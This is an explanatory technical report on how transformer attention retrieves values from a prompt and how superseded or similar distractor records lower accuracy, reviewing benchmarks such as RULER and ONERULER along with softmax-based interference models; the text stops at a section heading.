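# Distractor injection and proactive interference in language model retrieval

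## How a transformer looks up a value in its context

Proactive interference in a language model is the loss of accuracy that outdated entries in a prompt cause when the model is asked for the newest one. Distractor injection means deliberately adding similar entries to a prompt, either to measure this loss or to collect enough wrong answers to study. A small prompt in Wang and Sun's *Unable to Forget* (2025) lists three keys to track, including "visual art", followed by a stream of entries. The value of "visual art" is first Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat, and finally seascape, with entries about tools and landforms in between. At the end, the model must give the current value of each key, so the correct answer for "visual art" is "seascape".

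A record is a key and its value as they appear in the prompt, such as "visual art: Braque". The record with the correct answer is the target, and a distractor is any inserted record that resembles the target without holding the answer. The distractors here include three same-key rivals, which are records that give the queried key another value. All three hold superseded values, such as "Pollock", which were correct until a later record replaced them. The update count is the number of values a key receives, which is four in this prompt. Wang and Sun use update counts of up to 400, with 46 keys. The prompt has the same format as ordinary logs. For example, a patient's blood pressure may read 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, and a doctor who asks for the latest reading wants 125.

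In a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, all four records stay in the prompt, and the answer depends on which of them the network reads from when it produces the next word. An ordinary program would instead use a table in which each new value overwrites the old one.

### The parts that do the lookup

A model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The model uses the final vector at the last token to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a high logit is likely to come next.

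*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an attention head as a component that moves information by reading from the vector at one token and writing to the vector at another. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel. In the models discussed here, which produce text from left to right, a head can move information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an update cannot change the vectors at the tokens of the value it replaces.

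A head uses three matrices learned in training to compute a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token's vector. It then takes the dot product of the receiving token's query vector with the key vector of every token up to that point, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Each sum is the attention score for that pair of tokens. If the score is high, the head passes information from the scored token's value vector to the receiving token.

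Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, compare this lookup to recall from a cue. The query vector is the cue, the key vectors are the index, and the value vectors hold the content. They tested the comparison by swapping vectors between two prompts of equal length. When they swapped only the value vectors, the models tended to answer as if they had received the other prompt.

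The word "key" has two meanings here. The key of a record is a piece of text, such as "visual art". A key vector is a list of numbers, and every token, including colons and semicolons, has one for each head. The key vector through which a head finds "Braque" is at "Braque" itself, not at "visual art".

Softmax turns the attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. A token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times as much weight. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights. If one token has nearly all the weight, the result is close to a clean copy of that token's content. If several tokens share the weight, the result is a mixture of their contents, and giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others.

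The model adds the head's output to the vector at the receiving token. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum at each token the residual stream. The stream begins as the token's own vector and accumulates the contribution of every layer, so a later head can use what an earlier head added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

### The induction circuit

The best-understood lookup of this kind is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in very small models with two layers of attention and nothing else. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, explain it with two words. A prompt contains "Anna Oslo", and later on "Anna" comes up again. A model with the circuit will continue with "Oslo". The difficulty is that the query comes from the second "Anna" while the answer sits at "Oslo", and these two tokens have nothing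 in common. The circuit solves this in three steps:

1. Carrying: a head in an early layer reads from the token just before its own. At "Oslo", it adds information about "Anna" to the residual stream.
2. Matching: a head in a later layer computes its key vector at "Oslo" from a stream that now contains a trace of "Anna". The query vector at the second "Anna" matches that key vector, and "Oslo" receives most of the weight.
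3. Copying: the value vector at "Oslo" holds the identity of that token. The head adds this content to the stream at the second "Anna", which raises the logit of "Oslo".

The later head is the induction head proper. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that a single layer would not be enough, because "Oslo" and the second "Anna" share no information before any head has acted, so a query from the second "Anna" has nothing to match in "Oslo".

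The circuit works regardless of what the tokens mean. Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the earlier copy of the token that was due next. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define an induction head as any head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. They also suggest that large models contain looser versions, in which a similar token is enough for a match. Their evidence is causal for small models, where knocking out the heads greatly reduces the model's use of its context, and mostly correlational for large ones.

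The two-word example is too simple for real records, where a value such as "hook remover", from Wang and Sun's list of tools, takes up more than one token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found heads that copy whole lexical units like this, alongside the heads that copy token by token.

In "visual art: Braque" the colon stands directly before the value, as it does in every record about tools and landforms, so a circuit that carried only the previous token would make all the records look alike. Cheng and colleagues study the same problem with "Anna chose Oslo" and "Ben chose Rome". The key vector at "Oslo" has to include "Anna" as well as "chose", and they found that models can build such a vector, for instance by relaying information one token at a time through successive layers. Wang and Sun ask for answers of the form "The current value of visual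 art is ...", so the model has to produce the value at the token "is", and other heads must first have brought "visual art" there.

Much of the evidence for these steps comes from activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run to see whether the answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves one component's output from the Louvre run, then runs the Colosseum prompt with that output substituted in. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. Patching from an intact run into a damaged one finds activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and patching the other way finds activations that are necessary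 for it. The two tests can disagree when either of two heads could produce the behaviour alone, because damaging only one of them changes nothing. A result also holds only for the contrast between the chosen prompts.

Cheng and colleagues disrupted the carrying step in Qwen3.5-4B, a publicly released model, which cut the correct value's logit lead over a distractor by 1.44. Restoring only the undamaged key vector at the value's position recovered 1.42 of that. Across their experiments, restoring value vectors, the query or a key vector elsewhere recovered far less. This is good evidence that the lookup gets its address from the key vector at the value's position, at least on short synthetic prompts.

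### Why updates are hard for this circuit

When the prompt contains four records of one key, the carrying step delivers the same content, "visual art", to "Braque", "Pollock", "Basquiat" and "seascape". The four key vectors are therefore alike in content, and a query vector built from "visual art" matches each of them equally well. On content alone, a head that attended only to these four would put a quarter of its weight on each, and so three quarters on superseded values. A richer key vector separates Anna's city from Ben's, but it does not help here because the four records have identical wording up to the value. The text before each record does not mark "seascape" as the newest value either. The instruction comes just before "visual art: Braque", and an unrelated record about a tool or a landform comes just before each of the other three.

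The model must therefore use order to distinguish the four records. This information is available, since transformers receive each token's position in some form, and Elhage and colleagues found heads that respond mainly to relative position even in one-layer models. In a simplified picture, a record's attention score combines its match with the key, which is equal for all four records, and a bonus for coming late. The target scores clearly higher than the other three only if the bonus rises enough from one update to the next, but the bonus must not rise so steeply that a late record about landforms scores higher than the latest record about visual art.

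Retrieval is also harder because information flows only forward, from earlier tokens to later ones. The residual stream at "Braque" is the same whether the prompt stops at that record or continues with another 399 updates, so it cannot encode that "Pollock" came afterwards. The stream at "Pollock" may contain information about the earlier record, and so could in principle encode that this is the second value, but not that a third will follow. The model therefore cannot label an old record as out of date at that record's own position, and has to select the newest value at some later token, such as one in the question.

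A network can learn to make this selection. Cheng and colleagues trained small models with a single carry-and-match stage to return the latest value after overwriting, using sequences of 12 and 24 assignments. The models then made no errors on sequences of 40 and 64. They were hybrids, however, that combine attention with a recurrent layer. In the small controlled models that the paper describes in detail, the recurrent layer lets older entries fade, which may supply the order information that attention would otherwise have to get from position. The models were also trained on the same task they were tested on. A general-purpose model, trained mostly on ordinary text, may have learned this selection much less reliably.

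### Interference in the psychology of word pairs

Psychologists studied the same conflict between old and new associations in people long before language models existed. In the classic design, written A-B, A-C, a participant learns a list that pairs each cue word (A) with a response (B), then a second list that pairs the same cues with new responses (C). One such study, *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?*, gives the example of MOSS-NORTH followed by MOSS-DAMP. The experimenter later shows MOSS and asks for one of the two responses. Comparing these pairs with pairs that do not share a cue across the lists shows how much of the forgetting comes from the shared cue.

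Retroactive interference occurs when later material impairs recall of earlier material, as when having learned DAMP makes it harder to recall NORTH. Proactive interference is the reverse, as when having learned NORTH makes it harder to recall DAMP. Both terms also apply to records. A question about the current value of visual art tests for proactive interference from Braque, Pollock and Basquiat, while a question about its first value tests for retroactive interference from the three later records. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) ask language models both questions about identical sequences, so that only the question differs.

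People typically show both effects. According to the review *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition*, recall of the first response usually suffers when the second list reuses its cue. *Retrieval Competition in Proactive Interference* describes how proactive interference grows with the number of lists a person has already learned and eases when the material moves to a new category, such as from fruits to professions. Mercer and Fisher (2022), in *Magnitude and sources of proactive interference in visual memory*, found that a picture of an earlier target in a different state also disrupted responses, so the old item need not match exactly.

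Chattaraj and Raj describe retroactive interference as generally stronger than proactive interference in people, but add that the balance depends on the procedure. One exception appears in *Encoding contexts are incidentally reinstated during competitive retrieval*, where participants recalled the second response less often than the response of a control pair, and the first response about as often as the control. *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* also cites early experiments by Underwood and by Briggs in which retroactive interference had diminished after a day or two. Any statement that language models reverse "the human pattern" therefore compares them with a common result that has exceptions.

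The terms borrowed from research on human memory describe behaviour, specifically which material harms recall of which, so a model can fit them without sharing any mechanism with human memory. People can no longer see the word lists when they are tested, whereas a model has every record available when it answers. Interference in people also fades over a day or two, and a single pass through a prompt has no comparable delay.

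Wang and Sun also contrast language models with people, whose recall tends to level off once interference passes a certain amount. They cite research that attributes this to people actively unbinding outdated associations before storing new ones. They hypothesize that language models lack such a process, but did not test this inside a network. The hypothesis is plausible for the records themselves, because information flows only forward and an update cannot change what the model computed at an earlier one. But a query vector that strongly favoured late records would have much the same effect as forgetting the early ones.

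## Kinds of distractor and what multi-key needle tests measure

The superseded values in Wang and Sun's prompt are extremely hard to tell from the target, because the same words introduce "Pollock" and "seascape". Most published retrieval tests use distractors that are easier to distinguish, and some use only text that does not resemble the target. A retrieval score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what distractors the test used.

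### From neutral filler to superseded values

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The door code for the north warehouse is 4815", and the question at the end asks for that code. The table gives one distracting sentence of each kind, starting with the least similar to the door code sentence.

| Kind | Example | What makes 4815 the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | "The grass is green. The sky is blue." | No other sentence mentions a door code |
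| Format-only distractor | "The door code for the bakery is 2093." | The name of the place |
| Record with a similar key | "The door code for the north garage is 7720." | One word in the name of the place |
| Same-key rival, no order rule | "The door code for the north warehouse is 3356." | Nothing: both codes fit the question |
| Superseded value | The same sentence, placed before the target, with a question about the latest code | The order of the two sentences |

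Neutral filler only makes the prompt longer. A model can find 4815 by looking for the phrase "door code", or even for the only four-digit number, without using the word "warehouse".

A format-only distractor removes that shortcut. It has the target's wording but a different key, so the model needs the place to find the answer. In the lookup described earlier, the key vector at "4815" has to contain information about both "north warehouse" and "door code".

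With similar keys, such as "north warehouse" and "north garage", the query vector for the first also partly matches the key vector built from the second, so the target's attention score is likely to exceed the distractor's by a smaller margin. The question still has exactly one right answer, which a human reader would find easily.

A same-key rival can make the question ambiguous. If two sentences give the north warehouse different codes and the prompt has no rule for choosing between them, both codes are valid answers, and a tester who marks 3356 as wrong is not measuring retrieval. The tester can fix this by asking for all the codes or by adding a rule to the prompt, for example that later entries replace earlier ones. Under that rule, an earlier 3356 becomes a superseded value, even though its sentence is unchanged. If the rule instead selects the first or third code, the latest code is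 a distractor.

The table ranks distractors by how much they resemble the target. Only experiments can show how much each kind harms accuracy, and the best-known set covers only part of the table.

### RULER's retrieval tasks

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a researcher hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and asks the model for the fact in that sentence. Gregory Kamradt popularised the test in 2023, using neutral filler as the haystack. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) turned it into a family of tests with eight retrieval settings and needles of the form "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345".

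| Task | Records in the prompt | Rest of the prompt | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-key, passkey form | One word with a number | Repeated noise sentences | The number |
| Single-key, plain form | One word with a number | Essays | The number |
| Single-key, long value | One word with a 32-digit identifier | Essays | The identifier |
| Multi-key | Four words, each with a number | Essays | One number |
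| Multi-key, full haystack | As many word-number records as fit | Nothing | One number |
| Multi-key, full haystack of identifiers | As many identifier pairs as fit | Nothing | One identifier |
| Multi-value | One word with four numbers | Essays | All four numbers |
| Multi-query | Four words, each with a number | Essays | All four numbers |

The extra records in the multi-key tasks are format-only distractors. The mildest version has three. In the full-haystack versions, the number grows with the length of the prompt. If a needle takes up roughly 20 tokens, about 200 fit into 4,000 tokens and more than 6,000 into 128,000. The multi-value task uses same-key records but asks for all the values, so none of them is a wrong answer. No task in the set contains a superseded value.

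Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on 500 examples per task at each of six lengths, from 4K to 128K tokens. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the required value, so an answer that also listed a distractor's value could still pass. They published separate scores for the passkey and plain single-key tasks, and an average over all eight tasks. Removing those two scores from the average gives the mean of the six harder tasks, shown in the last three columns below.

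| Model | Plain single-key at 128K | Harder six at 4K | Harder six at 32K | Harder six at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 72% |
| Yi-34B | 100% | 98% | 93% | 87% |
| LWM 7B | 100% | 90% | 78% | 78% |

At 128K, every model in the table almost always finds a single needle, and most do clearly worse on the six harder tasks. Both kinds of prompt have the same length, so length cannot be the whole reason for the gap. But the gap is not a measure of interference, because three of the harder tasks could lower the mean even if no distractor misled the model. One requires copying a long identifier with no competitors, and two require four answers at once.

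Hsieh and colleagues found more direct evidence when they looked closely at Yi-34B, an openly released model from the Chinese company 01.AI. Its accuracy fell steadily as they added distractor needles, and it lost about 40 points when distractors filled the 256K-token haystack. Its wrong answers were often values belonging to distractor keys, and in the full-haystack version many came from records close to the target. Hsieh and colleagues infer that the model finds the right region but cannot pinpoint the record. This is plausible because a model that ignored the key would not be expected to pick records near the target, but they do not report how many errors fit the pattern.

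The other variants produced different errors in the same model. Asking for eight values instead of one lowered its score by about 15 points. When one key had several values, the model often repeated some of them and left others out. With 32-digit values in prompts of more than 128K tokens, it sometimes returned only part of the identifier. All of these errors can occur without the model confusing the target with a distractor.

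Format-only distractors can have little effect, as results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model of the same period, show. Its unadjusted average over all eight tasks at 128K was 99.6%, a total shortfall of 3.2 points. Even if the whole shortfall came from the hardest multi-key task, its accuracy there was at least 96.8%, with thousands of competitors in the prompt. A large number of similar records is evidently not enough to make a transformer fail when each record has its own distinct key. The best model of 2024 had saturated RULER's retrieval tasks up to 128K tokens, and the plain single-needle test no longer separated most of the other models.

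The scores at 4K are near-perfect partly because Hsieh and colleagues kept settings on which most models did well at that length. They wanted to see whether performance held up as prompts grew. They mention that more complex settings gave much worse results on shorter prompts, but they did not publish those results. RULER's curves therefore tend to show good retrieval that decays with length, and one can learn little from them about how much interference a short prompt can cause.

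### The same tests in 26 languages

Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *One ruler to measure them all*, translated this design from English into 25 other languages. Their benchmark, ONERULER, includes all 26 languages and has a multi-key task with one target and three format-only distractors hidden in the text of a book. They also added a task with four distractors and no target, where the correct answer is "none". This is a useful control because any number the model returns must either come from a record with the right format and the wrong key, or not come from the prompt at all.

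To make that answer possible, Kim and colleagues told the model in every retrieval task that the requested number might not exist. This sentence lowered accuracy even on the single-needle task, where the number was always present, and lowered it more in long prompts. In many of the errors, the model wrongly claimed that there was no answer. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a reasoning model, was especially prone to this mistake.

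A study of interference has to count wrong numbers separately from wrong answers of "none", because plain accuracy treats both as the same error. If the model answers 2093 to the question about the warehouse, the value came from a competing record. An answer of "none" means the model didn't accept any record, which can also happen when the prompt contains no competitors.

The results also depended heavily on language. At 64K and 128K tokens, average accuracy on the needle tasks was 88% in Polish, 83.9% in English and 62.1% in Chinese. The gap between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11 points at 8K to 34 points at 128K. Kim and colleagues suspect that training on long prompts includes too little text in the smaller languages, but Chinese does not fit that explanation well.

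These comparisons are harder to interpret because models split text into tokens differently. One Tamil document came to 42,124 tokens for Gemini and 103,990 for Qwen. The main results hold the number of tokens fixed, so some models received more text than others. Kim and colleagues repeated the tests with identical text, and the ranking of the models barely changed. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current systems.

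### Asking for one of several similar items

The multi-value task accepts all records with the same key, so the model doesn't have to choose among them. Other tests require the model to choose one using a rule about their order. Google DeepMind's Michelangelo (2024) includes one such task, multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR). The prompt is a long conversation in which a user requests many short pieces of writing, such as poems and riddles on various topics. The model must then reproduce one piece that resembles another in topic or format.

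In OpenAI's 2025 version of MRCR, the same request occurs two, four or eight times, and the model has to reproduce the response to one of them, for example the second poem about tapirs. The other tapir poems are same-key distractors, and the target is identified by its order. The score depends on how closely the output matches the requested text, so it reflects copying as well as selection.

Success on MRCR does not guarantee success on Wang and Sun's update test, where every question asks for the latest value. A model could label a poem as the second one while reading it and look up that label at the end, but it cannot label a record as the latest while reading it, because its representation of the record cannot depend on the text that follows.

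### Near misses in real documents

Magic numbers and repeated poems are artificial, and two recent benchmarks instead use distractors found in ordinary documents. *Beyond the Needle's Illusion* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies near misses, which are documents that almost answer a question but have the wrong entity, year or number. For example, a report on a company's 2021 revenue is a near miss for a question about 2022. In this report's terms, most near misses are records with similar keys.

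The benchmark has 483 questions and a store of 160,280 documents, which together contain 326 million tokens. To find near misses, Lin and colleagues used an embedding model, a network that turns each document into a vector so that similar documents have similar vectors. For each candidate question they retrieved the documents closest to it, leaving out those already known to hold the answer. A language model then sorted each retrieved document into one of three groups:

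- If it contradicted the question, the answer or the reference documents, they discarded the whole question.
- If it was similar but did not support the answer, they kept it as a distractor.
- If it supported the answer after all, they added it to the set of correct documents.

The rule about contradictions is sensible for a benchmark that needs one defensible answer per question. But it also removes same-key rivals, including outdated versions of the same fact, wherever the procedure detects them. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can tell a figure for 2021 from one for 2022, but not whether it can choose between an old and a new figure for 2022.

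Lin and colleagues gave language models the full collection at sizes that fitted into their prompts, and another model, Grok-4, rated the answers from 0 to 5. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, with 3.55 at 64K tokens, 3.45 at 256K and 3.28 at 1M. Grok-4.1-Fast fell further, from 3.45 to 3.01. A score of 3 means that an answer has the core information but is slightly incomplete or imprecise, so the loss from a sixteenfold increase in text was modest. The models also scored well below 5 at the smallest size, but it is unclear how much of that shortfall is due to distractors without scores for prompts that contain only the correct documents.

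The steep declines in the paper come from embedding retrievers, which rank documents by similarity and do not read them in a prompt. They had to find the correct documents in collections of up to 326 million tokens. The strongest retriever placed 93% of the correct documents in its top ten at 64K tokens and 68% at full size. For questions that needed several documents, the share with all of them in the top ten fell from 80% to 30%. This ranking does not use softmax attention over a prompt, so these figures are not evidence of interference in a language model's context.

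Lin and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is telling similar documents apart, not length alone. Their design cannot establish this for language models, because length and the number of possible near misses grow together. Each 64K collection holds the reference documents for one subject area. They added documents from other areas to reach 128K and 256K, then drew more at random from the store to reach 1M. Much of the added text may be less similar to the question than the original documents were. Comparing near misses with unrelated documents at equal length would test the claim directly.

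Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) come closer to such a comparison in *Haystack Engineering*. They took 500 questions about Wikipedia articles, and many of the questions need facts from two to four articles. Each prompt contained the necessary articles, and they filled the remaining space with the articles that a search method ranked highest for the question. One method, BM25, favours articles that share words with the question. Another, a small embedding model, favours articles with a similar meaning. Prompts of the same length therefore contain different distractors depending on the search method.

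Li and colleagues scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 75.95 with no distractors. At 128K tokens, it scored 67.58 with distractors from BM25 and 66.98 with those from the embedding model. Llama 3.1 70B dropped much further, from 67.7 with no distractors to 30.71 with BM25's and 25.85 with the embedding model's. At 128K, all 12 models scored lower with the embedding model's distractors than with BM25's, by an average of 2.5 points. Going from no distractors to 128K tokens of BM25 distractors lowered their scores by an average of 15 points.

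When Li and colleagues put the articles in random order, the average gap between the two methods at 128K was about 3 points, slightly larger than when each prompt listed the articles by rank. The gap therefore probably does not come from the ranking, which placed the necessary articles differently for each method. This is reasonable evidence that similarity of meaning does some harm beyond that of length. The effect is small, but the comparison is also mild, because articles that share many words with the question are already distractors of a sort. It does not show how 128K tokens of neutral filler would have affected the same models.

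A better search method does not always supply more harmful distractors. Li and colleagues re-ranked the articles with a version of PageRank, which uses the links between them. This generally brought more of the necessary articles into the top results and, with BM25, raised the models' scores by about 3 points on average at 128K, in both ranked and random order. Li and colleagues suggest that the links filter out isolated articles that resemble the question only on the surface. An article's measured similarity to the question is therefore only a rough guide to how much it will mislead a model.

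The order of the articles alone had a large effect on some models. With BM25 distractors at 128K, Gemma 3 27B scored 51.68 when the articles were ordered by rank and 38.93 when they were ordered randomly. The articles were nearly the same in both conditions, so the 13-point difference cannot come from their number or their similarity to the question.

Some lost points in this benchmark may also come from failures of reasoning. A model that finds both necessary articles can still combine them wrongly, and o4-mini's score of about 76 shows that the questions are hard even without distractors. Wikipedia is also a common source of training data, so a model may know an answer without reading the prompt. One advantage of artificial records is that a model can learn something like an invented door code only from the prompt.

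None of the tested models saturated either benchmark. The newest of them date from 2025, so the scores may understate what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do.

### Why a low score does not identify the cause

Length, the number of distractors, their similarity to the target and the need to count or order them can each lower a score. Published tests often change several of these at once. RULER's full-haystack tasks increase length by adding distractors, so the two rise together. Keeping three distractors and adding more essay text increases length alone, but it also moves the records further apart and further from the question.

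In the tests with real documents, the average similarity also changes with prompt length. *Haystack Engineering* builds its shortest prompts from the highest-ranked articles and adds lower-ranked ones to make longer prompts. The added distractors are therefore weaker on average, by the search method's measure, than those already in the prompt. If accuracy levels off at 128K, the model may be handling interference well, or the added distractors may be too weak to reduce accuracy further.

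The word "needle" can refer to a record the model has to return or to one it has to ignore. *Needle Threading* (2024) reports that context length affected accuracy far more than the number of needles or their positions. Those needles are items the model must retrieve, so the result does not show that competitors are harmless. When the haystack is made of other records, a longer context also contains more competitors, and their effect would appear as an effect of length. The paper also found that models retrieved several needles more easily when the needles were close together, so tests have to control spacing as well.

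The need for order is, in principle, the easiest of these factors to isolate. A tester can keep every record in the prompt and change only the question, from "list all the codes for the north warehouse" to "give the latest code". If the model can list every code but names an old one as the latest, it has access to the right value but fails to select it. However, the number of required answers also changes, and RULER's multi-value results show that listing several values is itself difficult. Chattaraj and Raj avoid this problem by asking one question about the first value and another about the latest, since each requires a single value.

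To separate the effects of length and competition, the tester has to replace distractors with the same amount of neutral filler. Wang and Sun's update test also needs this control, because each new value of a key both lengthens the prompt and adds a competitor.

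## How softmax attention divides itself among competing matches

Softmax converts each attention score s into exp(s), which is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power s, and divides by the total over all positions. Target attention is the share of a head's weight that falls on the target:

target attention = exp(target's score) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

For simplicity, each record counts as one position here. The formula is easier to use in terms of the score margin, which is the target's score minus a competitor's. Dividing top and bottom by exp(target's score) gives

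target attention = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(−margin) over all competitors)

A competitor that ties with the target adds 1 to the sum, one that trails by 3 points adds 0.05, and one that trails by 10 points adds 0.000045. A thousand dissimilar tokens that each trail by 10 points therefore add 0.045 in total and leave the target with 96% of the weight, while three near-copies that tie with the target add 3 and leave it with 25%. Liu (2026) uses this contrast in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* to argue that retrieval depends more on what a prompt contains than on how long it is.

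Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured attention scores in Llama 3.1 8B, using the heads that attend most strongly to the passage with the answer. Repeated filler sentences scored about 7 to 10 points below that passage, while passages on the same topic without the answer scored only 2 to 3 points below it. The average gap between filler and on-topic passages was 5.83 points. Because softmax exponentiates scores, a gap of that size gives one on-topic token about as much weight as 340 filler tokens. These scores are averages over whole passages, and a passage with a few very high-scoring tokens can take more weight than its average suggests.

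### An interference curve from a single margin

Suppose that n competitors all trail the target by the same margin D. The sum then has n equal terms:

target attention = 1 / (1 + n · exp(−D))

Because n equals exp(ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm, n · exp(−D) is the same as exp(ln n − D). Target attention is therefore a logistic curve in ln n, an S-shape that falls from 1 towards 0. It passes 0.5 where n equals exp(D). If exp(D) is 20, which means a margin of about 3, the curve has these values:

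| Competitors (n) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target attention | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

On a logarithmic axis, the middle of this curve stays within 0.02 of a straight line from n = 5 to n = 80. An experiment with 100 trials per point has a standard error of about 0.05 near the middle, so it would not reveal the bend.

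On a linear axis, the curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. Gao and colleagues prove that it has the same shape for prompts of fixed length in which on-topic passages replace weaker distractors. The softmax denominator grows linearly with the number of replacements, so each one lowers target attention by less than the one before.

A larger margin moves the logistic curve to the right without changing its steepness. Target attention always falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over an 81-fold increase in n, from about 2 competitors to 180 in the example. Averaging over keys with different margins gives a flatter curve. With three keys for which exp(D) is 4, 20 and 100, the same fall takes a 280-fold increase. The average also stays within 0.02 of a straight line over a 64-fold range of n, compared with 16-fold for one key. A published curve that averages over dozens of keys could therefore look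 straight over most of its length even if the curve for each key is clearly S-shaped.

This calculation is only an illustration, because attention share does not measure accuracy. At n = 400 the target has 5% of the weight and each competitor has 0.24%. If the competitors all hold different values, a model that returned the value with the most weight would still be right every time. Errors therefore need another cause. The scores may vary so much that attention goes to the wrong record, which is a selection error. Or attention may reach the target while content from other records corrupts the output, which is a readout error. Competitors that share a value can also cause errors, because their weights add together.

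### The strongest of many distractors

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, start from variation in the scores. The more distractors a prompt contains, the more likely it is that at least one of them scores very high. They make three assumptions:

- The prompt has one target, whose score never exceeds a fixed ceiling.
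- The scores of the N distractors are independent draws from one normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
- When target attention falls below some threshold, the model is no more accurate than a base rate, such as the accuracy of guessing.

The proof considers only the highest-scoring distractor. Take a threshold of one half. If a single distractor outscores the target, the target has less than half of the weight that the two share, and the remaining distractors can only reduce this further. Let q be the probability that one distractor stays below the ceiling. All N of them stay below it with probability q^N, and so

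accuracy ≤ base rate + (1 − base rate) · q^N

If the ceiling is three standard deviations above the distractors' mean, q is 0.99865, and q^N is 0.87 for 100 distractors, 0.58 for 400 and 0.26 for 1,000. This decline stops only if the ceiling rises with the highest of N random scores, which for a normal distribution is roughly σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. The target's margin over the average distractor must therefore grow at least as fast as the square root of ln N. Going from 100 distractors to 10,000 raises the required margin only from about 3.0 to 4.3 standard deviations.

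Ghaffari and colleagues interpret N as the number of distractors that can seriously compete with the target, not the number of tokens. That is sensible, but it makes the bound hard to test without an independent way to count those distractors, and they did not measure this number.

In their first experiment, they hid a fact in prose from a novel, along with several decoy sentences that gave other values in the same phrasing. GPT-4o found the fact in all 10 trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in 8 of 10 with 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences each. All six wrong answers were decoy values, so the errors clearly came from competition, but ten trials per length are too few to show much about how accuracy changes as the text grows.

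A second experiment kept the prompt at 300 records and about 20,000 tokens and changed only the type of distractor. The questions were about fictional characters, such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?"

| Distractors | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated objects | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same fictional world, other attributes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same wording, different character | 88.9% | 96.7% | about 85% |
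| Same wording and surname | 100% | 98.3% | about 89% |

All three models did worst in the third row, which has format-only distractors. This supports the idea that shared wording creates competition at equal length. However, only Claude's drop is statistically significant, and it comes from four wrong answers among 36 usable responses. More than a third of the calls to Claude failed, as did 96% of those to Gemma. Oddly, distractors with the same surname did less harm, although they resemble the target in wording and in part of the key. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that first names remained a useful cue, but first names also differed in the third row. With so few errors, chance is at least as good an explanation.

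GPT-4.1 cited the correct record even when its answer was wrong. This looks more like a readout error than a selection error, although a citation does not show which records the model attended to.

The largest losses came from an experiment with Gemma 3 4B. Each prompt had one sentence with a secret code and 50 distractors. Some distractors were decoys that repeated the sentence with a different code. These decoys were same-key rivals, and the prompt had no order rule or anything else that marked one code as correct. The table's last column, which is not from the paper, gives the accuracy of choosing a code at random.

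| Decoys | Accuracy in 15 trials | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 35 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The two columns agree about as well as we could expect from 15 trials. A random choice among one target and k decoys succeeds with probability 1/(1 + k), which is also the target's share of attention when the margin is zero. Ghaffari and colleagues correctly conclude that a few confusable decoys cause most of the damage, but any reader would show the same pattern on a question with several equally good answers.

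They also tested the assumption of normal scores, using the logarithm of the attention that each distractor sentence received. The scores were not normally distributed in Gemma 3 4B, and in both Gemma and Llama 3 8B they were not independent at N = 100. The highest standardized score in Llama averaged 2.29, 2.63 and 2.96 for 20, 50 and 100 sentences, close to the 2.45, 2.80 and 3.03 that √(2 ln N) gives. However, √(2 ln N) overestimates the average maximum for such small numbers, which weakens this evidence. The highest of 100 independent normal scores averages about 2.5, so the measured maxima were larger than the assumptions imply. Gemma also answered every question correctly in this test, so its scores can't be used to explain what causes errors.

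### Why a square root and a logarithm can both be right

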